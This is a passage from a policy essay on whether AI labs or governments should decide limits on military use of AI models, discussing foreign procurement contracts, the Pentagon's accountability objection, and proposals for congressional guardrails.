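Sales to foreign governments can replace some lost income, but they don't necessarily give suppliers more say over terms. Britain's standard contract for cloud services lets a supplier attach its own terms, but the government's terms take priority if the two conflict. The British government's 2025 memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services are not legally binding. British defense policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons, which lets the ministry decide how much involvement is appropriate.

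France has reduced its dependence on foreign suppliers. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use the French lab Mistral's models on French infrastructure. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not replace suppliers' restrictions on those systems. Israel went further than France with its 2021 cloud contract, which reportedly bars suppliers from restricting how the government uses their services.

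Foreign buyers therefore probably help a lab most through ordinary civilian sales, which make a refusal at home easier to afford. But Commerce's June order showed that Washington can cut off an American lab's foreign customers within days, so a lab with large sales abroad relies less on the Pentagon but still needs the US government to allow those sales.

### Who should decide?

Whether a lab should be able to restrict a lawful military is a separate dispute. The Pentagon's argument about unelected executives is most persuasive if one imagines a lab with different politics. If Anthropic can refuse to support surveillance, another lab's owner can refuse to support a war he dislikes, and voters cannot remove him. Ukraine faced a similar problem with Musk's decision on Starlink coverage near Crimea.

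The best reply to the Pentagon's objection is that a lab declining to sell isn't commanding an army, since the government can buy from someone else. Federal agencies also routinely accept vendors' standard licenses. But this reply weakens as a lab's lead grows, because a government with no good alternative has to accept the lab's decision. The objection is therefore weakest against a lab that is barely ahead, which is also the lab the Pentagon can most easily replace.

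The labs' defenders say that a seller may decline work its product cannot do safely, and that the law does not yet account for what AI can do with purchased data. The Pentagon's defenders can answer that the military should test reliability for itself, and that Congress's failure to ban a practice may be deliberate. The Senate had a bill on purchased data but did not take it up. On this view, a company that bans the practice anyway is taking a side in an unresolved political dispute.

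Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide work on evaluating major weapons and assessing risks to civilians. That weakens the answer about testing and makes a supplier's warning more important.

Others think neither executives nor officials should have the last word. Toh and Ayoub want rules and oversight from purchase through deployment, and the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers in October to put such rules in the defense bill. Legislation would address both the Pentagon's complaint about accountability and the labs' complaint about outdated law, but Congress may take years to act, and the labs release new models every few months. In the meantime, a lab could make its own terms easier to defend by agreeing that a restriction will lapse once Congress legislates on the same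 use. That would leave the final decision to elected lawmakers while still restricting the Pentagon until they act.
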